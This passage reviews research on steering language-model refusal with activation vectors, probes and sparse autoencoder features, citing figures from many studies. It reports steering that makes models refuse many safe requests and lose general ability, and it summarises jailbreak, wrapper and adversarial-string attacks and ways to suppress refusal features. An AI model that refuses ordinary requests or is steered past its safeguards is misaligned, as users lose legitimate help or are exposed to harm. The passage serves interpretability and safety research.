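Σₕ is the covariance of all the activations, harmful and harmless. In the toy example, the gap between the two lists raises the variance of the first number from 1 to 2 and leaves the other entries of Σₕ unchanged. Multiplying Σₕ by the probe's weights, (0.78, −0.62), gives (1.06, 0), which points in the direction of the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) show in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that this happens for any Fisher discriminant. So an engineer who trains a probe and then corrects its weights for steering gets roughly the same vector as from subtracting the means.

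### What later layers respond to

The pattern may not be the right vector to add. It describes how activations differ between two lists of prompts, while steering depends on how later layers respond to the added vector. If those layers based refusal on a score β·h, the best vector of a given length would point along β. A probe's weights would be ideal if they matched β, but training fits them to the engineer's labels without using the later layers.

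In a post for EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, affine edit co-author Nora Belrose worked out what to do when β is unknown. The argument rests on one weak assumption about the model's own score, that it predicts the engineer's labels better than a constant guess would. This can hold even when the labels are noisy and the model tracks a concept that only correlates with them.

Under that assumption, β·v must be positive. If it were zero or negative, the harmful prompts would on average score no higher than the harmless ones, and the score could not predict better than a constant. The assumption does not restrict the component of β perpendicular to v, so a steering vector that also has a perpendicular component might move the model's score in the wrong direction, by any amount. Steering along v can't do this, so the mean difference has the best worst case.

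Suppose the later layers in the toy example add the first number to twice the second, so that β = (1, 2). This score separates the lists, though poorly. Adding a vector of length one along the mean difference raises the score by 1. Adding a vector of the same length along the probe direction changes it by 0.78 − 2·0.62, or about −0.47, so the model would refuse less even though the probe is the better detector.

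Belrose's theorem guarantees only the sign of the effect, not its size, and it assumes that the model's score is linear. It also does not account for side effects, so a mean difference that carries traces of topic and style will push along those too. The worst case it covers may be unlikely. Still, the theorem is a good reason to start from the mean difference when nobody knows what the later layers compute.

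### Weights of the wrong length

The length of a mean difference is the distance between the two means, but the length of a probe's weights reflects how steeply the probability rises as an activation crosses the boundary. In the toy example, the weights have length 7.1, although the means of the two lists are only 2 apart. If every activation were twice as large, the mean difference would double but the weights would halve.

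Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, examine this problem in an idealised case where each activation with the behaviour equals its paired activation without the behaviour plus a fixed vector. The mean difference recovers that vector exactly. A trained classifier may find nearly the right direction, but the vector's length must be chosen separately. Im and Li follow a common convention by setting it to the standard deviation of the activations along w. In the toy example that length is 0.91, and adding the scaled vector moves the first number by only 0.71, about a third of the gap. In their data from a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, the classifier's vector for corrigibility (an AI's acceptance of correction) pointed in a similar direction to the mean difference but was much shorter.

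They also prove that the mean difference is the optimal steering vector, in the sense that it minimises the average squared distance between each shifted activation and its partner. The proof is sound, but the mean of any set of points minimises the average squared distance to them, so the result shows little about behaviour. It bears on refusal only if moving an activation close to its partner makes the model behave as it does with the partner activation, which is an empirical question.

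The wrong length is the easier problem to fix, since an engineer tunes the strength a anyway. It matters more when researchers compare methods over a fixed range of strengths, because a vector that is too short can do worse for that reason alone.

### Comparing directions at a fixed side effect

Researchers noticed early on that the better detector was not the better steering vector. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues used probes on individual attention heads to make a model more truthful, and Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark studied how models represent true and false statements. Both groups found that the mean difference could steer better than a probe. In AxBench, a later benchmark of many methods, probes and mean differences detected about equally well but differed in steering. These studies compared two fixed directions at a chosen strength, so one could steer better partly because it disturbed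 the model more.

Sadeghi and Becker's study, from November 2026, deals with both limitations. They test a continuous family of directions between the probe and the mean difference:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹v

I is the identity matrix, so λ adds the same amount to the variance of every dimension. At small λ the formula approaches the Fisher discriminant, or its closest equivalent when Σ has no inverse because there are fewer examples than dimensions. As λ grows, the added term outweighs Σ and the direction approaches the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker state λ as a multiple of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, because τ is about 0.01 in Llama and several thousand in Gemma. In the toy example τ is 1, and the direction moves from (0.78, −0.62) at λ = 0 to (0.93, −0.37) at τ and (1.00, −0.07) at 10τ.

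They then compare the directions at strengths that cause equal side effects. For each direction, they find the strength at which the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences shift by a fixed average KL divergence, and they measure the steering effect there. The divergences they use are small, between 0.001 and 0.003, so the steering is weak, probably far weaker than what makes a model refuse a question about yoga. The overall pattern was the same at a quarter to four times the chosen divergence.

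Sadeghi and Becker tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, mainly on truthfulness and sentiment rather than refusal. For truthfulness, they estimated directions from true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions and measured how far steering raised the probability of the true answer over the best false one. For sentiment, they used Yelp reviews and measured the odds of a positive word after "Overall, the experience was".

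Detection worked best near λ = τ in every model, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 along the plain mean difference. Steering worked best at larger λ, between 10τ and 316τ. The steering effects below are given as multiples of the mean difference's effect at the same level of side effect.

| Concept and model | λ = τ (near the best probe) | λ = 10τ | λ = 100τ |
|---|---|---|---|
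| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 |

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the measurements at ten depths in each model, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probing directions were. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference had almost no steering effect. This is evidence against the pure probe, but it does not show that the pure mean difference steered best in all 59 combinations.

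Most of the pattern follows if only the part of a push along the mean difference changes the behaviour. The effect of a direction is then its cosine similarity with the mean difference, multiplied by how much harder the budget allows it to push. At the probe end of the family, the cosine was only 0.25 to 0.46, compared with 0.78 in the toy example, while the budget allowed a push just 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard. Across the whole family, the predicted effects correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 or above in all six combinations of model and concept.

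The account falls short for some of the intermediate directions. For sentiment, directions chosen on one half of the test data steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference on the other half. A moderate correction for covariance can therefore help, and if the same held for refusal, it would be an easy way to improve steering. But the main experiment used long extracts of reviews for the probe and short prompts for steering. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, the gain vanished in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. For truthfulness, no intermediate direction beat the mean difference by the 10% they had required in advance, although some did at other layers. With matched texts, one did in Gemma, mainly because the mean difference had lost two thirds of its effect.

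The concept closest to refusal that they tested was the third, "unknown", which makes a model more likely to reply that it doesn't know. They steered the models on factual questions and looked at wrong answers that the models rarely repeated when asked again. Steering with the mean difference turned 44% of these into abstentions in Llama, 30% in Qwen and 18% in Gemma, beyond those the unsteered models gave. With the probe direction, the figures were 32%, 28% and 18%. An abstention is a way of declining to answer, and here the probe was about as good in two of the three models, so the large gap for truthfulness may not carry over to refusal.

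Probe directions had an advantage over mean differences when Sadeghi and Becker transferred both from one model to another with a linear map fitted on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's above-chance detection performance. Transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of their steering effect, which was less than the probes kept in 11 of 12 pairings. The map itself may cause some of that loss. The result favours probes for detecting a concept in a new model, but not for steering it.

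### Steering refusal itself

There is less direct evidence on refusal. Im and Li tested it as one of seven behaviours, using multiple-choice questions with one answer that refuses and one that doesn't. They used the same layer for every method and chose the strength on separate questions, from multipliers between 0.5 and 3. The model chose the refusing answer 90% of the time with the mean difference and 80% with the classifier's weights. With the sign reversed, it chose that answer 20% and 48% of the time, respectively. Vectors from principal component analysis gave about 65% in both directions, so the unsteered model probably refused at about that rate. If so, the classifier's weights moved the rate by roughly 16 points either way.

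This result clearly favours the mean difference as engineers would normally apply it, but it is weaker evidence that its direction is better. The multipliers stop at 3, so the classifier's shorter vector may never have been scaled up enough to have its full effect. Another of Im and Li's results fits that explanation. On questions where the unsteered model already preferred the intended answer, adding the mean difference lowered that answer's probability for all seven behaviours, by 7 to 53 percentage points, while the classifier's vector raised it slightly for all seven. A longer vector seems to have a larger effect, which helps where the model is wrong but does damage where it is already right.

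Both vectors had little effect on refusal in free text. GPT-4 rated the replies on a ten-point scale, and the ratings with the vector added and with it subtracted differed by 0.4 points for the mean difference and by zero for the classifier. For three of the other behaviours, the classifier's vector had the larger effect.

Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, compared vectors from a linear probe and from a mean difference in Llama 2 7B, using harmful and harmless prompts like those of Arditi and colleagues. They used each vector to strengthen refusal, then ran three automated attacks designed to bypass it. The attacks succeeded 10%, 4.4% and 5.0% of the time against the probe's vector and 10%, 7.8% and 1.0% of the time against the mean difference, so neither was consistently better. General ability was similar, at 47.3% and 47.2% on MMLU and 21.8% and 22.6% on GSM8K. The comparison includes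 neither over-refusal rates nor an unsteered model, so it can't show whether either vector is more specific.

Zhu and Khalili's main proposal is a probe with a curved boundary. When harmful and harmless activations have different covariances, a flat boundary is no longer the best one, and the optimal score includes products of pairs of numbers:

f(h) = hᵀAh + w·h + b

This score rises fastest in the direction 2Ah + w, which depends on the activation. Steering along it pushes each prompt in its own direction, toward the harmful group's centre and away from the harmless group's. The three attacks succeeded 9%, 4.0% and 1.0% of the time against this version, in each case no more often than against either fixed vector. Yet the curved versions were not reliably better detectors. Their accuracy on held-out prompts ranged from 88.9% to 94.7%, compared with 92.9% for the linear probe. Detection accuracy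 is therefore a poor guide for choosing a steering vector, even among probes.

Zhu and Khalili also measured KL divergence in their truthfulness tests, where the result depended on the model. In Llama 2 7B, the mean difference scored 18.8% on a combined measure of true and informative answers and the linear probe scored 13.3%, both with a divergence of 0.005. In Gemma 3 12B, the scores were almost equal, at 16.4% and 16.0%, but the mean difference caused nine times as much divergence as the probe. Zhu and Khalili tuned each method's strength for accuracy and did not hold divergence fixed, so weaker steering along the mean difference might have done as well.

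A covariance correction is also possible without training a probe. García-Ferrero and colleagues compute a "ridge mean difference" for politically sensitive questions, using prompts that the model refused and prompts that it answered:

v ∝ (Σ₀ + λI)⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

This is nearly the same as Sadeghi and Becker's family, but Σ₀ is the covariance of the answered prompts alone, and λ is fixed at 0.01. When the correction was tested for reducing political refusals in an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it helped with one training set and hurt with the other.

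To induce refusal, they used a version that also gives more weight to prompts with a clearer refusal or answer. Without steering, the model refused 25% of questions about world politics. Weak steering raised this to nearly 50% with minimal effect on 100 general prompts, and stronger steering raised it to 72% with a modest rise in general refusals. When they aimed for 100%, the model refused most of the general prompts too. They did not test the plain mean difference for inducing refusal, so the correction may or may not explain the useful range below 72%.

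## Finding a sparse autoencoder feature for danger or refusal

A mean difference combines all the differences between two lists of prompts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can help separate them, because many of the directions in its dictionary have a meaning that people can recognise, such as infectious disease, fraud or apology. An engineer who found the right direction could in principle steer refusal without also steering topic and style. That direction is hard to find because the dictionary has tens of thousands of entries, and many that look relevant have little effect on refusal.

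### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a list f of feature activations, with one number for each dictionary entry:

f = σ(W·h + b)

The function σ sets weak values to zero, so most features are inactive on any given token. The decoder then multiplies each feature's activation by that feature's decoder direction and adds up the results:

ĥ = f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂ + … + c₀

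Here dⱼ is the decoder direction of feature j, c₀ is a constant vector, and ĥ approximates the original activation. The remainder, e = h − ĥ, is the reconstruction error. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to minimise

L = |h − ĥ|² + λ·(number of active features)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards using few features. The training text has no labels, so the autoencoder learns a refusal feature only if that feature helps it reconstruct activations from few features.

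In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 features for Alibaba's Qwen3 chat models, aiming for 80 or 160 active features per token. Their σ is JumpReLU, which keeps a value if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature and otherwise sets it to zero. The Qwen team's own SAEs, described in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), keep the 50 or 100 largest values.

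The resulting dictionary is neither complete nor unique. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a study of SAE steering, cautions that the features may not cover everything the model represents. A larger dictionary also tends to split a broad feature into narrower ones, so a model's refusal feature may be one entry in one SAE and several in another. Joad and colleagues allow for this by averaging the decoder directions of several refusal features.

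### Adding a direction or clamping an activation

The simplest way to steer with a feature, as He and colleagues do, is to use its decoder direction as the steering vector, so that h' = h + a·dⱼ. The SAE is then needed only to find the direction and doesn't have to run while the model replies.

The other way is to clamp the feature. The engineer runs the encoder on each activation, replaces fⱼ with a fixed value c, and runs the decoder. If the engineer also adds the reconstruction error back, the result is

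h' = h + (c − fⱼ)·dⱼ

Clamping is therefore the same addition with a strength that depends on how active the feature already was.

Suppose an SAE for the toy example has one feature per axis, with decoder directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a threshold of 1. (A real SAE has many more features than axes.) The harmful activation (3.5, 0) gives feature activations of 3.5 and 0. The harmless activation (0.5, 1.5) gives 0 and 1.5, because 0.5 is below the threshold. Clamping the first feature to 3 moves the harmless activation to (3.5, 1.5) but moves the harmful one back to (3, 0). Adding 3 times the first decoder direction instead gives (3.5, 1.5) and (6.5, 0), which shifts both activations by the same amount in the same direction.

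Clamping a feature can amplify it on some prompts and suppress it on others. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, uses addition to avoid this problem. Clamping has the advantage of setting the feature to the same level on every prompt, much as affine editing does for a mean difference. To be sure of never lowering the feature, an engineer has to clamp it above its highest natural value or use addition.

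Some implementations of clamping leave out the reconstruction error, so the model predicts text less well even without steering. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced the activations at one layer of Gemma 2 2B with their reconstructions. The model's cross-entropy on general text rose from 2.86 to between 2.99 and 3.17, depending on the layer. Adding a decoder direction to the residual stream avoids this increase.

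### Why a feature for dangerous text may not cause refusal

The encoder determines when a feature is active, but the effect of amplifying the feature depends on how later layers respond to its decoder direction. A feature that is active on the word "bomb" may help the model keep track of the subject, whether the text is a news report or a harmful request. Amplifying that feature could make the model write more about bombs without making it refuse.

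Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separate features that mainly detect patterns in the input from features that mainly drive the output. For each feature, they first apply the model's final output step directly to the decoder direction, a technique known as the logit lens. This gives 20 tokens that the feature would promote if no later layers intervened. They then compute two scores:

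- The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20.
- The output score measures how far the feature promotes those 20 tokens in practice. Arad and colleagues amplify the feature after the neutral words "In my experience," and take the best-placed of the 20 tokens. The score is the rise in p·(1 − r/V), where p is the token's probability, r is its rank and V is the size of the vocabulary.

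They scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed, and in between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both. For example, a layer 8 feature that is active on "primary" had an output score of almost zero, and steering strongly with it made the model repeat the word "school". A layer 22 feature for hair had an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

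Arad and colleagues then used Gemma 2 9B to rerun the SAE part of AxBench, where SAE features had steered poorly. Dropping features with output scores below 0.1 raised the steering score from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. They describe the gain as two- to threefold, but that is relative to AxBench's published scores of 0.19 and 0.14. Their rerun scored higher than those even without the filter. The filter also seems to drop concepts that have no effective feature, whereas AxBench scored the mean difference (0.32 and 0.16) on all concepts. The results are good evidence that selection matters, but weaker evidence that selected features steer better than a mean difference.

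The output score can also be low for features that cause refusal. It is high for features that make the model produce their associated words, such as "hair" for a hair feature. A poison feature might cause a refusal through several later layers without making the word "poison" more likely, so it would get a low score.

Even a feature that promotes refusal can be too weak on its own. *REINS* (2026) tests harmful requests hidden inside complex wrappers and finds that existing methods, which steer along a single SAE direction, don't reliably make the model refuse them. It proposes that this happens because features supporting a harmful continuation remain active. *REINS* therefore suppresses those features while amplifying the ones for refusal, so an engineer has to find both kinds.

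### Searching by label, activation or direction

The quickest search uses automatic text labels. Researchers collect passages that strongly activate each feature and ask a language model to summarise what the passages have in common. An engineer can then search the summaries for words like "refusal" or "danger". The labels describe only when a feature is active, so they have the weakness just described, and they can also be too narrow or wrong. One of the Llama features that Yeo and colleagues linked to refusal has a label about advertising and promotional content, so a search for "refusal" would miss it.

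A second method compares feature activations between two sets of prompts. If s is the difference in a feature's average activation, the ranking has a simple relation to the mean difference. Every activation is the sum of its active features' contributions, a constant and an error, so averaging over each set and subtracting gives

v = s₁·d₁ + s₂·d₂ + … + (difference in average error)

When all the decoder directions have length one, ranking features by s ranks the parts of the mean difference by size. The contrast still has the same flaws. For example, a feature for full stops would score highly if the two sets were punctuated differently, but the engineer can now see that feature and leave it out.

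The largest parts do not always cause refusal. When Yeo and colleagues selected features by their highest activation within a prompt and altered them, Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.2% to 23.2%, so the selection had included features that the model needs for arithmetic. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise finds, for several steering methods and tasks, that the features with the highest statistical scores are not the best choice. Features whose directions resemble a linear probe's tend to steer about equally well, which suggests that one concept has been split among several features and that a good selection should include them.

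He and colleagues use a smaller contrast. They take one harmful request with a refusal as the reply, keep the features that are active on at least five tokens of the reply, and try each in turn. O'Brien and colleagues had found their Phi-3 Mini feature from a single prompt in a similar way. In Qwen3 4B, the feature He and colleagues selected raised refusals from 69% to 95% on unsafe XSTest prompts and from 3% to 52% on safe ones. A random feature lowered refusals of the unsafe prompts to 2%. Many of these replies may have been gibberish rather than compliance, because He and colleagues count refusals by stock phrases and believe that the random feature disrupted the model's behaviour in general.

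A third method takes a known refusal direction, usually a mean difference, and ranks features by their decoder directions' cosine similarity to it. This requires no further prompts. In Yeo and colleagues' tests, it worked well on Llama 3.1 8B but poorly on Gemma 2 2B, where it probably favoured features from the layer that the refusal direction came from.

Researchers can also rebuild the known vector from a few features. In a test on Phi-3 Mini, two features replaced a refusal vector with no loss of effect. One was active on warnings about obscene content and the other on apologies. Ranking features by the difference in activation between harmful and harmless prompts picked out the same two. The agreement is encouraging, but the test used only one model and 100 prompts, and the results were sensitive to the number of features.

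### Estimating each feature's effect from gradients

None of these rankings measures what a feature does to the reply. Activation patching measures it directly. Take two similar prompts, one that asks for the steps to build a bomb and one that asks for the steps to build a cake. The model is likely to begin its reply to the first with "I", as in "I am sorry", and its reply to the second with "Here". A simple score for the model's leaning is

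m = P("Here") − P("I")

The researcher runs the model on the bomb prompt, replaces one feature's activation with its value from the cake prompt, and records the change in m. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers with tens of thousands of features in each, so testing every feature this way could take more than a million runs.

Attribution patching estimates all the changes at once from gradients:

effect of feature j ≈ (∂m/∂fⱼ)·(fⱼ on the cake prompt − fⱼ on the bomb prompt)

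Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 on the bomb prompt and 0 on the cake prompt, and raising it by 1 lowers m by 0.1. The estimated effect is (−0.1)·(0 − 4) = 0.4, so the feature contributes substantially to the refusal. The calculation takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass for the gradients. It assumes the slope stays the same between the two activations, which may be false for a large change. Yeo and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging the slope at ten points between the two activations.

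A larger problem is that m depends only on the first word of the reply, while a refusal takes many. On Gemma, attribution patching alone ranked features for creativity and programming syntax near the top. Yeo and colleagues therefore use it only after narrowing the field:

1. Compute mean differences between harmful and harmless prompts at every layer and choose the most effective one. It came from layer 15 in Gemma 2 2B and layer 11 in Llama 3.1 8B.
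2. At each layer, keep the ten features whose decoder directions are closest to that vector.
3. Apply attribution patching to these features only, and keep the 20 with the largest estimated effect.

Yeo and colleagues use the mean difference again in the third step. Attribution patching needs two prompts of equal length, so instead of a harmless prompt, they use a second run of the harmful one, altered with the mean difference so that the model complies. Their method therefore breaks a mean difference into causal parts, and cannot replace it as an independent source of steering vectors. They accept that the method's success depends on the quality of the direction it starts from.

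Lowering the selected features made both models less likely to refuse harmful requests, which suggests that refusal depends on them. Yeo and colleagues also tried to induce refusal on 100 harmless Alpaca instructions. The features are almost inactive on such prompts, so multiplying their activations would have had little effect. The researchers instead clamped the activations to a positive value. Both models then refused, although Llama's replies degenerated quickly at higher values.

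Lowering the features had smaller side effects than intervening on the mean difference in Gemma, but larger ones in Llama. On general text, Gemma's cross-entropy rose from 2.85 to 2.89 with the features and to 2.94 with the mean difference. Llama's rose from 1.84 to 1.96 with the features and to 1.87 with the mean difference. Yeo and colleagues chose a separate set of features for each prompt and tested it on that same prompt. This is reasonable for studying how refusal works, but a deployer needs a fixed set that works on new prompts.

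### Harm features upstream of refusal features

Yeo and colleagues then asked whether the features they had found represent harm or refusal. They built one set of 20 features for each of seven categories of harmful request, including fraud and physical harm. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in the sets for all seven categories, and Yeo and colleagues call these refusal features. The labels of these features often concern caution or the need for approval. The remaining features, which they call harm features, appeared for only some categories and tended to represent subjects such as violence or drugs.

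If harm features trigger refusal features, lowering the harm features should weaken the refusal features. The suppression rate is the share of the refusal features' activation that disappears. Yeo and colleagues measured it at the post-instruction tokens, where refusal features are most active, and also recorded how far the probability of "I" as the first word fell. As a control, they lowered a random set of 100 times as many features.

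| Measure | Model | Harm features lowered | Random features lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression of refusal features | Gemma 2 2B | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Suppression of refusal features | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Drop in probability of "I" | Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Drop in probability of "I" | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 | 0.04 |

The results support a causal chain from harm to refusal, with some reservations. Yeo and colleagues had already selected the harm features for their effect on the word "I", so part of the drop in its probability was expected. The suppression of the refusal features is more informative, but in Llama the random set produced more than a third as much suppression. Yeo and colleagues also sorted features into the two groups by how many categories they appear in, not by what they represent. They suggest that some features shared by several categories, which concern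 legality or consequences, may be intermediate steps between harm and refusal.

Another of their experiments supports the distinction. They trained one classifier on the refusal features' activations and another on the full activations, using plainly worded harmful and harmless prompts. They then tested both on harmful requests disguised to look harmless. The models had answered these requests, so a classifier that tracked refusal should label them "harmless". The classifier on refusal features did so for 85% of them in Gemma and 66% in Llama, compared with 52% and 3% for the classifier on full activations. The refusal features seem to track whether the model will refuse, even when it answers requests it should refuse. The classifier on full activations would have been better for detecting harm, since the requests really were harmful.

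*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025), an earlier forum study, traced the chain in the opposite direction and used it to induce refusal. The study began with a mean difference at layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B. It then computed the gradient that shows how activations at layer 5 would have to change to increase the component along that vector. It ranked the layer 5 features by their influence on refusal, using the dot product of this gradient with each feature's decoder direction.

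They tried this on three borderline prompts that Gemma answers: how to hug a person, how to test a new bacterium in a laboratory, and how to get a client to pay for a service. The most influential features included sexual content for the first, infectious disease for the second and scams for the third. Adding one of these features to the prompt's tokens, at about its highest natural activation, made the model refuse for a matching reason. With the scam feature added, for example, the model answered the payment question by saying it would not explain how to scam people. The features that pushed most strongly against refusal of the hugging prompt concerned social gestures, farewells and greetings.

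In Arad and colleagues' tests, features this early in the model had output scores near zero, yet the harm features here caused complete refusals. Both results can hold if an early feature changes how the model interprets the subject of a request, and later layers then refuse it as they would any other request on that subject. This makes harm features risky for a deployer. Amplifying a scam feature may catch more scams, but it can also make the model mistake an ordinary question about an invoice for a scam. A test with three handwritten prompts and an arbitrarily chosen layer is too limited to show how often that would happen.

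### Predicting how a feature will steer

Engineers usually test each candidate feature at many strengths. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) show that the decoder alone can be used to partly predict which features will respond. They selected 75 to 300 refusal-related features for each model and layer. For each feature, they found the smallest strength that raised the refusal rate on 100 safety-related prompts by ten percentage points, and compared it with the feature's neighbour density, which is the average cosine similarity between its decoder direction and the 50 nearest others.

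Features in crowded neighbourhoods needed less strength. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the rank correlation between density and required strength was −0.55. In Gemma 2 2B it was −0.29 at layer 20, −0.51 at layer 22 and close to zero at layer 24, near the end of the model. In Llama 3.1 8B it was about −0.2 at both layers tested. Qwen3 8B showed no correlation among the features that reached the target. Those that never reached it tended to be in crowded neighbourhoods, the opposite of the pattern in Gemma.

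The likely reason is that steering along one direction also steers along similar ones. If two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.4, adding one at strength 5 moves the activation by 2 along the other. This helps when a feature's neighbours, the features with similar directions, also promote refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal-related direction as those of hard-to-steer features.

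Crowded features may make less specific steering vectors. Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects, but Duan did, for 300 general features in each of four models. In GPT-2 small, crowded features disturbed more of the other features in a later layer, with a correlation of 0.47. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best single predictor of disturbance was how strongly a feature's decoder direction directly affects the output tokens. For the same effect on the output, features that Duan's combined predictor rated as clean disturbed about a quarter fewer others than those it rated as messy. Prediction was weakest in Gemma 2 2B. Duan did not study refusal features in particular, so whether the refusal features that are easiest to steer are also the least specific remains untested.

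### Which models and layers have a published SAE

An engineer can get a mean difference or a probe from any layer of any open model by running a few hundred prompts, but an SAE feature is available only for a layer on which someone has trained an SAE. For that training, He and colleagues used 14 GPUs and between 5 and 9 billion tokens of text per model, so most engineers depend on published collections. The table lists the main ones, including Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope and its successor, Gemma Scope 2. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes the successor, which Neuronpedia's *gemma-3-27b* page dates to December 2025.

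| Collection | Models | Layers covered | Type of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | All for 2B and 9B, but only some for 27B | Mainly base |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | All | Base |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, up to 27B | All | Base, with versions fine-tuned for chat |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | All | Base, except Qwen3.5 27B |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (He and colleagues) | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B | All, but only the first nine for 8B | Chat |

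A collection of sparse autoencoders that is missing some layers can be unusable for refusal steering. He et al. steered the two smaller Qwen3 models at layers 18 and 19, but for the 8B model their collection so far covers only much earlier layers.

The type of model matters because a base model has only been trained to continue text, not to act as a chat assistant. An SAE trained on its activations has therefore seen little of the chat template and few refusals by an assistant. Such SAEs still work reasonably well on chat models, and Yeo and colleagues used them throughout their main experiments. But when they passed Gemma's refusal direction through the SAE, the reconstruction had a cosine similarity of only 0.86 with the original, which leaves about a quarter of the direction's squared length unexplained (1 − 0.86² ≈ 0.26). Further training the SAE on real chat conversations raised the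 similarity to 0.98 and reduced the unexplained share to about 4%.

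## What amplifying a refusal feature does to safe requests and general ability

In a 2024 study revised in 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that amplifying an SAE refusal feature made a model refuse far more unsafe requests, but also made it refuse many safe ones and lose accuracy in general knowledge and arithmetic. These side effects indicate that the feature did not isolate refusal from everything else. Later results suggest that choosing features more carefully reduces the side effects without removing them. Steering only on prompts that a classifier flags as unsafe reduces them much more.

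### One feature in Phi-3 Mini

O'Brien and colleagues used Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft chat model that already had extensive safety training. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after layer 6. Then they asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail, which it refused to write, and collected the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of the refusal.

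They clamped each of these features at 12 while the model replied to 250 prompts from WildGuard, a test set of safe and unsafe prompts, many written in the style of attacks. Feature 22373 produced the most refusals of unsafe prompts, so they used it in the main experiments, clamped at 10 or 12. For comparison, they used a plain system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) to tell the model to be responsible, avoid harmful or misleading content, and stop engaging with users who kept rephrasing a request to get around the rules.

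| Measure | No steering | System prompt | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Unsafe XSTest prompts refused | 90.5% | 96.5% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 21.6% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
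| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 67.2% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

O'Brien and colleagues describe the clamp at 10 as the best balance. On WildGuard, it adds 32.3 percentage points of wanted refusals and 34.6 points of unwanted ones. Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 is a much worse tradeoff, adding 5.4 points of wanted refusals and 27.7 points of unwanted ones.

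Even a clamp of 10 would work poorly for most deployers, because their users mostly send safe requests. Suppose 1% of 10,000 requests are unsafe. The clamp would make the model refuse about 32 more unsafe requests and about 3,400 more safe ones. The real number of safe requests refused would probably be lower, since everyday requests look less suspicious than many of WildGuard's safe prompts.

The system prompt raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts by 11.2 points and of safe ones by 12.1, almost the same ratio as the clamp. It did worse than the clamp on XSTest, where the model refused more than half of the safe prompts. But it hardly affected accuracy, while the clamp at 10 lowered MMLU by 10 points and GSM8K by 12.5. The system prompt would therefore be the better choice for a deployer who needed only a modest increase in refusals. The clamp can raise refusals further, to 90% or more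 of unsafe prompts, but it also makes the model less capable.

### Resistance to attacks

O'Brien and colleagues also tested conversations in which another model leads Phi-3 Mini toward a harmful request over up to ten turns. These attacks succeeded 55.9% of the time without steering, 42.7% with the clamp at 10 and 32.6% with the clamp at 12. The system prompt did slightly better, at 29.4%, but a separate run with what appears to be the same prompt gave 71.2%. They attribute the discrepancy to the difficulty of using a language model as the judge. Differences of ten or twenty points in this test are therefore weak evidence that one defence works better than another.

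Steering against attacks that append a machine-generated string to the request reduced general ability much less. Clamping feature 22373 and a second refusal feature, 20528, at only 4 cut the success rate of these attacks from 53.8% to 13.0%. MMLU accuracy fell by 3 points and GSM8K accuracy rose by 2. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such strings work by suppressing refusal features, so a small clamp is enough to keep the features active.

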